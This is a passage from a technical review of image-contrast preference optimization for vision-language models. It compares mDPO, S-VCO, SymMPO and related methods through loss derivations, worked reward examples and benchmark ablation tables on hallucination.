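Under the original image, the reward for "no one" is 2 higher than the reward for the other answer, which gives a DPO loss of 0.127. The reward for "no one" is also 2 higher under the original image than under the second image, so the image loss is 0.127 too. Yet the model prefers "no one" by the same margin for either image. It has learned to give any answer a lower reward when it receives the second image.

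This gap also affects the theory in *PEA-DPO*, which uses the same kind of image comparison. Feng and colleagues show that the change in the image term $\Delta_m$ between two images has two parts. The first is how much more likely the preferred answer is with the original image, which the loss increases. The second is how much less likely the rejected answer is with the original image, which the loss doesn't constrain. They argue that the first part matters more because it directly favours the correct answer. But the second can cancel the first, as in the table, so their argument doesn't prove that the method reduces across-image insensitivity.

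### Results on Bunny and LLaVA-1.5

The image comparison could still improve models in practice. Wang and colleagues trained both models with DPO and with mDPO on the same 10,000 Silkie pairs.

| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object | AMBER responses with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bunny-3B | None | 2.11 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
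| Bunny-3B | DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 2.19 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Both models hallucinated much less after mDPO than after DPO. The differences on Object HalBench and AMBER are too large to attribute to chance. The MMHal-Bench gains are less certain, especially LLaVA's gain of 0.25. About half of Bunny's gain on that benchmark came from the twelve questions with false premises.

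Coverage was lower after mDPO than after DPO for both models. LLaVA's coverage was only 2.7 points lower, while its share of responses with a hallucination was 10 points lower. Bunny's coverage was 6.7 points lower. Leaving out objects at random would remove real and imaginary ones in equal proportion, so the models must have become more selective. They could have done this by recognizing objects more accurately or by leaving out objects in which they had low confidence.

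People also compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench after DPO and mDPO training. Wang and colleagues report that the mDPO answer was at least as good on 89% of the questions, and the DPO answer on 68%. So mDPO won on 32%, lost on 11% and tied on the rest. With 96 questions, that is about 31 wins and 11 losses, which supports the automatic evaluation, where mDPO's answers also scored better.

### How much the image term adds

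These comparisons change two things at once, because mDPO adds a reward anchor as well as the image term. Wang and colleagues therefore trained Bunny with each addition separately. Two other studies removed only the image term from their objectives.

In *CHiP*, Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on the RLHF-V pairs with an image term and two finer comparisons of the answers. One gives extra weight to the segments that differ between the preferred and rejected answers, and the other adds a penalty computed token by token. *PEA-DPO* changes the DPO loss itself. The table shows MMHal-Bench scores with and without the image term.

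| Model | Rest of the objective | Without the image term | With the image term |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 2.28 | 2.50 |
| Bunny-3B | DPO and the anchor | 2.36 | 2.96 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | DPO | 2.73 | 2.78 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | CHiP's answer comparisons | 2.70 | 2.89 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | PEA-DPO's answer comparison | 2.81 | 3.02 |

The image term raised the score in every row. The gain of 0.60 for Bunny with the anchor is larger than the standard error of a single score. The other four gains are about as large as that error or smaller, and all five were measured on the same 96 questions.

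Other benchmarks give stronger evidence. Adding the image term to CHiP's answer comparisons reduced the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucinated object from 9.2% to 4.9%. Adding it to plain DPO reduced the share only from 11.0% to 9.8%, or about four of 300 descriptions. In *PEA-DPO*, the image term lowered the CHAIR score on AMBER from 2.5 to 1.9. In the ablations described earlier, the image comparisons in OPA-DPO and P²-DPO each lowered the AMBER hallucination rate by about four points.

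The image term might have helped for a reason unrelated to the image. It includes the preferred answer's reward under the original image, so it gives the model an extra push towards the preferred answers. The anchor is a rough check on this, because it also pushes up that reward but uses no second image. The anchor alone raised Bunny's score by only 0.08, so the extra push is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

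On Bunny, the two additions together gained 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. CHiP shows a similar pattern on Object HalBench, where the image term worked better alongside the finer answer comparisons. One possible reason is that a model can satisfy the image term by making the answer less likely under the second image, which doesn't improve its answers about intact images. Adding a term that favours correct answers under the original image would then make the image term more useful. Noise in a single run could also explain much of the difference.

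*PEA-DPO* shows that much of a method's improvement can come from parts other than its image term. The full method has some of the best hallucination scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B. After training, 10.3% of the model's AMBER responses contained a hallucination, down from 36.4%, and its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.11 to 3.02. Without the image term, the MMHal-Bench score still reached 2.81, so more than three quarters of that gain came from the comparison between answers. Feng and colleagues had replaced the standard DPO loss for that comparison with a different one.

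Their replacement drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token, and swaps the sigmoid for a function whose gradient is constant until the difference reaches a target and zero after that. In DPO, an easy text cue gradually weakens the training signal. With this function, the signal stays at full strength until the target is met, but an easy text cue can still switch it off by meeting the target.

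The published target for the image comparison is a log-probability gap of 4.5 per token. Since a log-probability cannot exceed zero, the answer's average log-probability under the masked image would have to fall below −4.5, a typical token probability of about 0.01. Many tokens in any answer are words like "the", which a model can predict without an image, so reaching the target would require the model to become bad at ordinary grammar whenever it receives a masked image. The image term therefore probably never switches off and keeps pushing down the probability of answers under masked images throughout training.

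These ablations all mainly measure hallucination, but Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a broader comparison in *RE-ALIGN*. They trained each of two LLaVA models twice on the same preference pairs, once with standard DPO and once with an image term added. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image term raised the score from 66.3 to 68.1 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and from 30.9 to 32.1 on MM-Vet. It added 0.3 on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, and 0.2 on MMBench, a general test. Scores on the three versions of POPE changed by +0.5, +0.1 and −0.1.

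A version of LLaVA-1.6 gained more on POPE, between 0.6 and 1.6 points. Standard DPO had barely changed either model's scores, so most of the small improvement came with the image term. These results make it less likely that the image term only teaches models to mention fewer objects, because a short answer to a science question has no doubtful objects to leave out.

Most of these models are old (LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and LLaVA-1.6 from early 2024), and a newer VLM with a stronger vision encoder might gain either less or more from an image term. *RE-ALIGN* also improved Janus-Pro, a 2025 family of models that both generate images and answer questions about them. The 1B version's POPE scores rose by about two points, but Xing and colleagues did not separate the effect of the image term from that of the new preference pairs.

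### Choosing the second image

The image comparison teaches the model little unless the second image meets two requirements. It has to fit the answer less well than the original does, or training penalizes the model for a correct answer. It also has to be similar enough to the original that the model must look at the relevant details to tell them apart. If the second image is a photograph of a kitchen, the model can quickly learn that an answer about a motorcycle doesn't belong with it. The pair then loses most of its weight in training before the model has learned to check whether anyone is riding the motorcycle.

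Fu et al. and Feng et al. each compared several choices for the second image within their own method. In the table, the first two columns of scores are for LLaVA-1.6-7B and the last two are for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Higher scores are better on MMHal-Bench, and lower scores are better on the other two measures.

| Second image | CHiP: Object HalBench | CHiP: MMHal-Bench | PEA-DPO: AMBER CHAIR | PEA-DPO: MMHal-Bench |
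|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (no image term) | 9.2% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.81 |
| Original with added noise | 4.9% | 2.9 | – | – |
| Original with a selected 9% masked | – | – | 1.9 | 3.03 |
| Original with 30% of blocks masked | – | – | 2.8 | 2.64 |
| Random crop | 5.8% | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.69 |
| Rotated original | 7.8% | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.47 |
| Black image | 9.4% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.90 |
| Random training image | 10.9% | 2.9 | – | – |

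Using a poorly chosen second image can give worse results than leaving out the image term. In CHiP, black images and random images both led to slightly more hallucinated descriptions than training without the term. In PEA-DPO, crops, rotations and random blocks all gave lower MMHal-Bench scores than training without it. Some of these differences are noise, but they suggest that the image term's benefit depends on getting details right, such as the choice of second image.

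Crops beat black images on the object measures in both studies. On MMHal-Bench, black images did better than crops in PEA-DPO and worse in CHiP. The gap is 0.2 in one study and 0.4 in the other, and the benchmark is small, so the difference between the studies may just be chance.

Fu and colleagues conclude that a second image works better when it resembles the original. They tested different amounts of noise and got the best results with a middle level, 500 steps of the process diffusion models use to turn images into noise. They suggest that with fewer steps the images are too similar for the label to be clear, and that with more steps the difference is too easy to spot. The poor results with random images fit this account, and Wang and colleagues also found that random images worked less well than small crops.

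Rotation fits less well, since a rotated photograph keeps nearly all its content. Fu and colleagues suggest that rotation changes the visual tokens too much, while Feng and colleagues attribute its weakness to keeping too much of the original image. Both groups offered these explanations after seeing their results. The more basic problem is that, for many questions, the same answer is still true of the rotated photograph.

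Feng and colleagues' own method masks a random 9% of the image, repeats this 30 times, and keeps the version that CLIP rates as least similar to the original. It did best on every measure, but the comparison didn't include a random 9% mask, so we can't tell whether the advantage came from the selection or from the smaller mask.

CLIP also chooses the mask without using the question. In the motorcycle photograph, it would probably favour masks that hide the motorcycle, since that changes the overall content most. But the question is about the rider, and "no one is riding it" is still true when part of the motorcycle is hidden. Adding a rider to the photograph would make that answer false.

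The crop that worked best in the mDPO experiments is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues call it "crop 0-20%", which could mean that the second image keeps up to a fifth of the original or loses up to a fifth. In later papers, Xing and colleagues describe it as masking 20% of the visual tokens, while Feng and colleagues call mDPO's second image "completely uninformative". If the crop removed only a fifth, most answers would still be correct and the training would often penalize the model for giving them. If it kept only a fifth, the second image would usually lack the information needed to answer. The result could therefore favor either mild or severe damage to the image.

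*RE-ALIGN* retrieves a similar photograph from the training set instead of using a damaged image. It also uses that photograph to write the rejected answer. GPT-4o mini removes the words about objects, attributes and relationships from the preferred answer, and the VLM fills the gaps using the retrieved photograph. If the result is too close to the preferred answer, the method tries the next photograph. This check makes it more likely that the preferred answer is wrong for the retrieved photograph, although the two answers may also differ because the VLM filled a gap wrongly.

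The rejected answer should fit the retrieved photograph better than the preferred answer, at least when the VLM has described that photograph correctly. The data could therefore support another comparison, in which the rejected answer becomes the preferred one under the retrieved photograph. This would cancel the benefit of any text-only cue, but Xing and colleagues do not use it. Their loss compares the two answers under the original photograph and the preferred answer under both photographs, which still allows the unconditional preference in the earlier example.

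Two other methods from 2025 use more than one extra image. LPOI masks an important object, restores it in stages, and trains the model to rank the images by how much of the object is visible. MISP-DPO compares the original with several rejected images that differ from it in different ways. A reward that ignores the image still can't lower the loss. If the model has to pick the original out of four images, for example, such a reward gives each a probability of a quarter, so the loss stays at log 4, or about 1.39. Using several images may help because the set can include both easy and hard ones, so some still provide a signal after the model has learned to recognize the others.

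### Image-DPO and questions with unexpected answers

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* trains models with the image comparison alone. Its method, Image-DPO, has no rejected answers. A VLM chooses ways to generate or edit images, then writes questions and answers about the results. The second image is a blurred, pixelated or edited copy. Editing can change the content so that the answer becomes false, which noise and blur cannot reliably do. (The published formula compares probability ratios without their logarithms. This is presumably a misprint, since the derivation follows DPO.)

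The paper also introduces ViLP, a benchmark that comes closer to testing use of the image than the hallucination benchmarks do. It has 300 questions, each with three images that require different one-word answers. People would expect one of these answers from the question alone, but not the other two. For example, one image for a question about the shape of a soccer ball shows a torus-shaped ball. In the main version, a sentence before the question hints at the expected answer.

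Without images, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 92.3% of the time and never gave either unexpected answer. People answered 98.3% of the unexpected cases correctly, compared with 70.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original 2025 comparison, and 29.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the 600 unexpected cases after different kinds of training.

| Training | With the hint | Without the hint |
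|---|---:|---:|
| None | 29.7% | 37.7% |
| Standard DPO on the generated images | 31.3% | 37.8% |
| Standard DPO on corrupted copies of them | 31.0% | 37.5% |
| HA-DPO | 33.0% | 38.5% |
| Image-DPO | 34.2% | 39.3% |

The third row is a control in which standard DPO was trained on images with the same corruptions. It tests whether Image-DPO did better merely because the model trained on more varied or damaged images. The control didn't reproduce the gain, which suggests that the comparison between images mattered. It also scored lower than Image-DPO on MM-Vet, 30.3 against 32.3.

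The control isn't ideal, because it rewards the model for preferring the right answer when the evidence for it is blurred or gone, which could teach the model to rely on its language prior. But standard DPO performed almost the same with clean and corrupted images. This result resembles the tie in the Bunny experiment and has the same weakness, since standard DPO hardly improved the model.

Image-DPO's own advantage is modest. It answered about 19 more of the 600 cases correctly than the control did with the hint, and 11 more without the hint. HA-DPO, an earlier method that applies ordinary answer comparisons to different data, came within seven cases of Image-DPO with the hint. The model's accuracy on the expected answers also rose from 71.3% to 75.0% in the version with the hint, so it did not simply learn to avoid whatever answer the text suggested.

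Cambrian-8B improved far more, from 8.7% to 20.8%, but probably for a different reason. Before training, in 62% of cases with the hint, it failed to follow instructions such as to answer in one word. The experimenters judged by hand that 59% of these failures were correct in substance, which would put its real accuracy near 48%. Learning to answer in one word could account for the whole improvement.

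On NaturalBench's strictest measure, which requires correct answers to both questions for both images, Image-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 12.7 to 14.2 and the 13B version from 14.8 to 17.2. The VaPR models, trained with standard DPO on answers with text cues removed, reached 14.5 and 18.2 from almost identical starting points. On this benchmark, removing text cues helped at least as much as comparing images, though the training data differed, so this is not a direct comparison of the two approaches.

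## Is the image comparison sound, or can a shortcut pass it?

The image comparison that Wang and colleagues added to DPO cancels any reward that depends only on the text, but it does not guarantee that a model passes by reading the image. One objection is that the model can pass by noticing that the second image is damaged. Another is that the comparison departs from the derivation of DPO, because the partition functions of two different images do not cancel.

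### Recognizing a damaged image

In *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object to second images made by cropping or adding noise. Such an image has no definite relation to the answer, so a model can learn to reject unrealistic images without checking the details that the answer mentions. For example, it could lower the probability of "no one is riding the motorcycle" whenever an image looks noisy, whether or not the image shows a rider.

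The probabilities of all possible answers to an image add up to one, so a model cannot lower them all. If it lowers the probability of the answers in the training data, it has to raise the probability of others, such as "The image is blurry." It can easily do this, since the training data contain only one or two of the countless possible answers to each question.

To remedy this, Wu and colleagues propose making the comparison symmetric. They choose a second image that has its own correct answer and also train the model on the reverse comparison. If the second photograph shows a woman riding the motorcycle, "no one" should score higher with the original and "a woman" should score higher with the second photograph.

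### Two images and two answers

Let *y* be the correct answer for image *m*, and *y′* the correct answer for image *m′*. One symmetric loss compares the two answers under each image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sym}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(m,y)-r(m,y')\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(m',y')-r(m',y)\big)$$

Here *r* is the implicit reward, and the question is the same throughout. The table shows four models' rewards for the motorcycle example, where the second photograph has a rider and also looks artificial. The one-sided loss compares only the rewards for "no one" under the two photographs.

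| What the model learned | "No one", original | "A woman", original | "No one", second | "A woman", second | One-sided image loss | Symmetric loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text cue only | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.693 | 2.254 |
| Detecting the artificial image | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.127 | 1.386 |
| Text cue and detection | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0.127 | 2.254 |
| Image evidence | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.127 | 0.254 |

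On the one-sided comparison, the detector does as well as the model that uses the image evidence. The third model is the earlier example that satisfies both of mDPO's comparisons. Only the model that uses the evidence gets the symmetric loss below its value at the start of training, 1.386 (twice log 2).

This holds for rewards of any size. Suppose a reward is the sum of one number for the answer and another for the image. The image's number cancels within each of the two comparisons, which leaves margins of *d* and −*d*, where *d* is the difference between the answers' numbers. The loss is then

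$$\log(1+e^{-d})+\log(1+e^{d})\;\ge\;2\log 2$$

with equality only when *d* is zero. A text cue, a detector of damaged images, or the sum of the two therefore cannot lower the symmetric loss. The model has to learn which answer goes with which image.

A loss that compares the two images under each answer has the same minimum for such rewards. The answer's number cancels in this comparison, so the loss is 1.386 for the text cue and 2.254 for the detector.

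Symmetry does not exclude every shortcut, though. Suppose the second image in each pair is always artificial and its correct answer always describes something unusual. A model could match artificial images with unusual claims and ordinary images with ordinary claims. Its rewards would be the same as in the table's last row even if it never checked for a rider, so preventing this shortcut depends on the data, not the loss.

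### S-VCO's loss and data

Wu and colleagues call their method S-VCO. It compares each image with no image at all, using two terms for each answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attend}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(m,y)-r(\varnothing,y)\big)\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reject}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(\varnothing,y)-r(m',y)\big)$$

Here $r(\varnothing,y)$ is the implicit reward when the model receives only the question. The attend term rewards the model for favouring the answer more with the matching image than with no image. The reject term rewards it for favouring the answer less with the contradictory image than with no image. The full loss adds the same two terms for *y′*, with the two images swapped.

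The attend and reject terms for *y* do not stop a detector by themselves. If it gives any answer a reward of 1 with an original image, 0 with no image and −1 with an artificial one, each of these two terms falls from 0.693 to 0.313, but the two terms for *y′* rise to 1.313 each. Whenever the reward is the sum of one number that depends only on the answer and another that depends only on the image, the four margins add up to zero, so the full loss cannot fall below 4 log 2, or 2.773.

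The training data, called MVC, contain 11,149 pairs of images that differ in a specific detail. The detail is an object or one of its attributes in 7,189 pairs, a count in 919, and a position in 3,041. Wu and colleagues took the pairs from two existing collections, CounterCurate and FineCops-Ref. They filtered most of them by keeping pairs whose images had similar embeddings in SigLIP, an encoder of the kind VLMs use, but different embeddings in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. GPT-4o then turned each pair of captions into a question with two contrasting answers.

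Image generators or editors made the counterfactual images for every type except position changes, so nearly three quarters of the pairs could contain traces of generation or editing. GPT-4o rewrote both answers together, which should limit differences in style. It would not remove differences in plausibility, and the generated image could usually go with the less likely claim. Testing the trained model on pairs in which both images are generated would show whether it relies on this shortcut.

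### S-VCO compared with DPO and mDPO

The table shows the average relative improvement over the original model across nine measures from eight benchmarks. The second model is a version of LLaVA built to handle several images.

| Training | Data | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | VLFeedback | +0.8% | −0.1% |
| mDPO | VLFeedback | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| DPO | MVC | +7.5% | +4.7% |
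| mDPO | MVC | +1.4% | +4.7% |
| S-VCO without symmetry | MVC | – | +6.0% |
| S-VCO | MVC | +12.2% | +8.6% |

S-VCO did best on both models, but ordinary DPO on the same data achieved more than half of S-VCO's gain. Minimally different answers are useful even without an image comparison, as the VaPR experiments also suggested. mDPO's poor result with MVC on LLaVA-1.5 is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower to keep that run stable.

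Symmetry added 2.6 points on the Interleave model. Supervised fine-tuning on both images and their correct answers lowered the average by 2.0%, so S-VCO's advantage cannot come just from training on twice as many correct examples. Training with S-VCO on unfiltered pairs gave a 6.8% gain, so the filtering and rewriting also helped.

The averages depend heavily on MMHal-Bench, which counts twice, once for its score and once for its hallucination rate. On the Interleave model, the score rose from 2.74 to 3.28 and the hallucination rate fell from 46% to 35%. These two changes on a small benchmark make up more than half of the 8.6% average. Without them, the order stays the same but the differences are smaller, with average gains of about 5.0% for S-VCO, 3.5% for the version without symmetry, 2.8% for DPO and 2.2% for mDPO on MVC.

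S-VCO also raised the Interleave model's accuracy from 69.0% to 73.0% on MMVP, which tests visual details that CLIP tends to miss, and from 67.6% to 71.0% on CV-Bench, another vision test. Its ScienceQA accuracy fell slightly, from 74.8% to 73.9%. For every method, Wu and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates all the gains. Choosing checkpoints on a separate validation set would have given a fairer comparison.

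They also examined whether S-VCO helps more on benchmarks that require the image. They measured each benchmark's dependence on images by how much worse the original Interleave model performed without them. S-VCO's gains grew with this dependence, more steeply than those of DPO and mDPO, while fine-tuning did worse on the more dependent benchmarks. ScienceQA was among the least dependent, with images improving performance by only about 4%.

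One would expect this pattern if S-VCO improves the model's use of images. But the three benchmarks that depend most on the image, LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench, are also the only three where a GPT-4 model judges the answers, so gains there could partly reflect changes in how the model writes. Testing with questions that share one format but vary in how much they depend on the image would separate the two explanations.

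Other researchers have adopted parts of the method. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) adds a comparison between the matching image and no image to discourage shortcuts. *Learning More from Less* (2026) trains on pairs of charts with different correct answers, and reports that its data work with both mDPO and S-VCO.

### The perplexity test

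Part of the motivation for S-VCO was a test on 1,000 image pairs from CounterCurate. Wu and colleagues measured a VLM's perplexity on a caption when they gave it the matching image, a contradictory image or no image. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the caption's words a higher probability. A caption about a dog should have the lowest perplexity with the picture of the dog.

The average perplexity was lowest with no image and highest with the matching image. Wu and colleagues read this as evidence that the model disregards visual information. But a model that ignored images completely would have the same perplexity with either image, so the images must have had some effect, even though they didn't make the correct caption more likely.

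The worked example suggests one possible reason. If the contradictory images are mostly generated, they may be simpler and make any short caption more likely, whether or not it is true. Like the detector's effect, this one would depend only on the image. Scoring both captions under both images would cancel it, and the model would pass if switching to a caption's own image raised that caption's likelihood relative to the other's. The lower perplexity without an image could likewise come from format, if the model assigns more probability to longer descriptions when given an image.

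### The constant that does not cancel

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object to the mathematics of the image comparison. The full reward in DPO's derivation includes the term $\beta\log Z(m,q)$, which cancels only when both answers belong to the same image. For one answer under two images, the difference in full reward is

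$$r(m,q,y)-r(m',q,y)=u+c$$

where

$$u=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m',q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m',q)},\qquad c=\beta\log Z(m,q)-\beta\log Z(m',q)$$

The Bradley–Terry model then gives a loss of $-\log\sigma(u+c)$, while mDPO uses $-\log\sigma(u)$. If the true reward is fixed, *c* does not depend on the trained model, and the two gradients are

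$$-\sigma(-(u+c))\,\nabla_\theta u\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sigma(-u)\,\nabla_\theta u$$

The missing constant changes a pair's weight but not the direction in which it pushes the model. Suppose every answer earns a reward of 2 under the original image and 0 under the second. Then *c* is 2, and the pair should start with a weight of 0.119 instead of 0.5. Swapping the images makes *c* −2, and the weight should then be 0.881. Liu and colleagues argue that leaving out *c* makes a model attend too much to images with little information and too little to complex ones. They derive this effect but do not measure *c*.

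The mismatch can still affect the final model, because different pairs change the same parameters in different directions and the weights determine how much each pair counts. In a symmetric comparison of images, the constants for the two answers are *c* and −*c*. The initial weights then average 0.5, so the mismatch shifts weight between the two halves of the example without changing the total.

### Can the image comparison do without the constant?

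A reply can start from the result by Rafailov and colleagues that rewards differing only by a prompt-dependent term imply the same preferences and lead to the same best model. DPO in effect chooses the one of these equivalent rewards whose partition function equals 1 for every prompt. With that choice, *c* is zero and the image loss has the correct form.

For ordinary preference pairs, this choice is harmless. For image comparisons, it assumes that the reward does not favour one image over another independently of the answer. This seems reasonable because the labels record only which image an answer fits better, not which image people prefer overall. The image loss is therefore a defensible way to contrast images, but it does not follow from the original DPO derivation.

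Work on text-only models handles the same term in other ways. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that the term does not cancel when training uses single answers instead of pairs, so the model has to learn it explicitly. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) compares answers to different prompts and weights the comparisons by the prompts' similarity, assuming that similar prompts have similar partition functions. By the same reasoning, *c* should be small for two images that differ only in a detail.

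*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* gives another partial reply, as a justification for Image-DPO. The function $f(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$ is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$f(u+c)\;\le\;\tfrac12 f(2u)+\tfrac12 f(2c)$$

The left side is the loss with the constant. On the right, the first term is half the image loss with β doubled, and the second term does not depend on the trained model if *c* is fixed. Lowering the image loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss with the constant.

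The published proposition is stronger than this derivation supports, because it omits the factor of one half and the term with *c* and states that the image loss itself is an upper bound. With *u* = 2 and *c* = −4, the loss with the constant is 2.127, but the image loss with doubled β is 0.018. The full right-hand side is 4.009, so the inequality above holds while the shorter one fails. Omitting the extra term does not change which model minimizes the bound, but the bound can be far from the loss it is meant to control. The proof also concerns the Bradley–Terry loss, although the proposition refers to the reinforcement-learning objective.

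Image-DPO's printed formula omits the logarithms of the probability ratios, which would matter if the code also omits them. Both ratios start at 1. Lowering an answer's probability under the corrupted image can reduce that image's ratio only to 0, which would add at most 0.2 to the margin at a scale of 0.2. Raising the answer's log-probability by 20 under the original image would multiply the original image's ratio by almost 500 million. With logarithms, the 0.2 limit doesn't apply, and equal changes in log-probability under either image count equally.

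### SymMPO's loss

SymMPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, avoids the constant by comparing answers instead of images. It uses the symmetric loss from the worked example, which amounts to two ordinary DPO comparisons with opposite labels. Each comparison involves a single image, so the partition functions cancel.

SymMPO adds a penalty on the difference between the two margins. If Δ is how much training has favoured *y* over *y′* under *m*, in units of log-probability, and Δ′ is how much it has favoured *y′* over *y* under *m′*, the penalty is

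$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}}=(\Delta-\Delta')^2$$

Liu and colleagues justify this penalty by arguing that the two images are similar, so their margins should be too. The penalty also directly discourages preferences that don't depend on the image. If a text cue favours *y* by 20 under both images, Δ is 20 and Δ′ is −20, so the penalty is 1,600. With the published weight of 0.0001, this adds 0.16 to the loss. A model that favours the correct answer by 20 under each image receives no penalty.

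The full objective also contains a reward anchor for each image and the ordinary DPO loss, which has twice the weight of the symmetric loss. For the ordinary loss, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes preferred answers from claims that agree with a caption of the image and rejected answers from claims that do not. A text cue that distinguishes these two kinds of answers could lower the ordinary loss without raising the symmetric loss, because both answers in the symmetric comparison come from claims that agree with a caption.

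SymMPO uses the training image that CLIP rates as most similar to the original as the second image. Neither image has been edited, so a model cannot use traces of editing. But similar photographs can still differ in many ways. In one published example, a green forest with a rocky outcrop is paired with an autumn forest with a fallen log, and a model could match each answer to its image by season alone.

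### SymMPO's results and ablations

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image–question pairs, then removed parts of SymMPO in turn. HallusionBench tests language-driven errors and visual illusions. The AMBER column shows accuracy on its specific questions about objects, attributes and relations, and the last column shows the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object.

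| Training | HallusionBench | AMBER accuracy | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.7% | 71.8% | 2.26 | 56.5% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 71.3% | 2.44 | 12.9% |
| mDPO | 42.8% | 80.6% | 2.71 | 19.9% |
| SymMPO | 44.3% | 82.6% | 2.89 | 19.5% |
| – without the symmetric loss | 43.2% | 81.7% | 2.53 | 18.1% |
| – without the margin penalty | 44.5% | 82.0% | 2.40 | 21.1% |
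| – without the anchor | 40.8% | 79.5% | 2.39 | 21.6% |

SymMPO was slightly better than mDPO on all four benchmarks. The same was true of the 13B model, which scored 84.9% on AMBER after SymMPO and 83.8% after mDPO. These gains are much smaller than mDPO's gain over DPO on AMBER.

Removing the symmetric loss lowered AMBER accuracy by only 0.9 points and slightly improved Object HalBench results. But the margin penalty and one of the anchors still used the second image and its answer, so this does not show that symmetry is unimportant. Removing the margin penalty lowered the MMHal-Bench score by 0.49 but barely changed results on HallusionBench or AMBER, where removing the anchor hurt performance the most.

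DPO hallucinated in the fewest descriptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that their captions covered the overall scene better than fine details, so the preference data contained errors about those details. These errors might explain why all the methods have trouble with detailed descriptions, but not why DPO did better than the others on the same data.

SymMPO also outperformed mDPO when the second image was cropped, noisy or generated, but not when it was black. Unlike mDPO, SymMPO needs an answer for the second image, and the question has no meaningful answer when that image is black. Half of SymMPO's symmetric comparison then becomes uninformative.

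### How much the constant matters in practice

In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on shared data. They fine-tuned two LLaVA models on correct answers, then applied each method with either generated images or careful edits of the originals as the second images. The table shows the average score on five benchmarks of hallucination and visual perception.

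| Method | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, generated | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, generated | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

mDPO omits the constant and SymMPO does not need it, yet their scores never differ by more than 0.2 points. mDPO is ahead in two columns and SymMPO in the other two. This comparison used SymMPO without its ordinary DPO term. Still, it suggests that correcting the derivation makes little difference by itself. S-VCO's large lead over mDPO in its own paper did not recur either, which may be due to the different data or to mDPO's anchor, since S-VCO's original loss has none.

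Deng and colleagues also tried to isolate the mismatch. Training on image comparisons alone gave a score 1.97 points lower than DPO when the images were generated and 0.56 points lower when they were edited. They attribute this to the partition functions, and the smaller gap for the edited images, which are more similar, fits that explanation. But the experiment also removed the comparison between answers, so the model was never trained to choose between two answers to the same image. That could lower its scores even if *c* were zero.

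The paper's own method, IC-VCO, places both images in one prompt, tells the model to respond based on the first or the second, and compares the two answers. Both answers share the same prompt, so the partition functions cancel, and the model can still compare the images directly. Changing the instruction instead of the answer brings back the partition-function mismatch, which lowered performance, but by less than in the single-image experiment.

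IC-VCO had the best average in every column, leading by about 1.2 points on the Interleave model and less than 0.5 on OneVision. But the Interleave model's accuracy on AMBER's questions about relations fell from 74.5% before any training to 70.5% after training on edited images. Only 828 of the 19,453 edited pairs concern relations.

The choice of images had an effect of similar size. Deng and colleagues used a VLM to choose one detail, an image editor to change it, and the VLM again to rewrite only the corresponding words of the answer. CLIP similarity averaged 94.7 for the edited images and 72.9 for the generated ones. Every method scored 0.08 to 1.23 points higher with the edited images, and these pairs were harder for the models to rank correctly during training.

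Harder pairs leave less room for shortcuts based on overall style, but the matching shortcut from the worked example could still work. In every pair, an editor has altered one image. In 81% of the pairs, the edit makes a false detail from the original rejected answer true. A model could learn to match traces of editing with the kinds of detail that models tend to hallucinate. Running the original image through the same editor, with a change that does not affect the answer, would put those traces on both images.

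## Why does the preferred answer become less likely, and do anchors prevent it?

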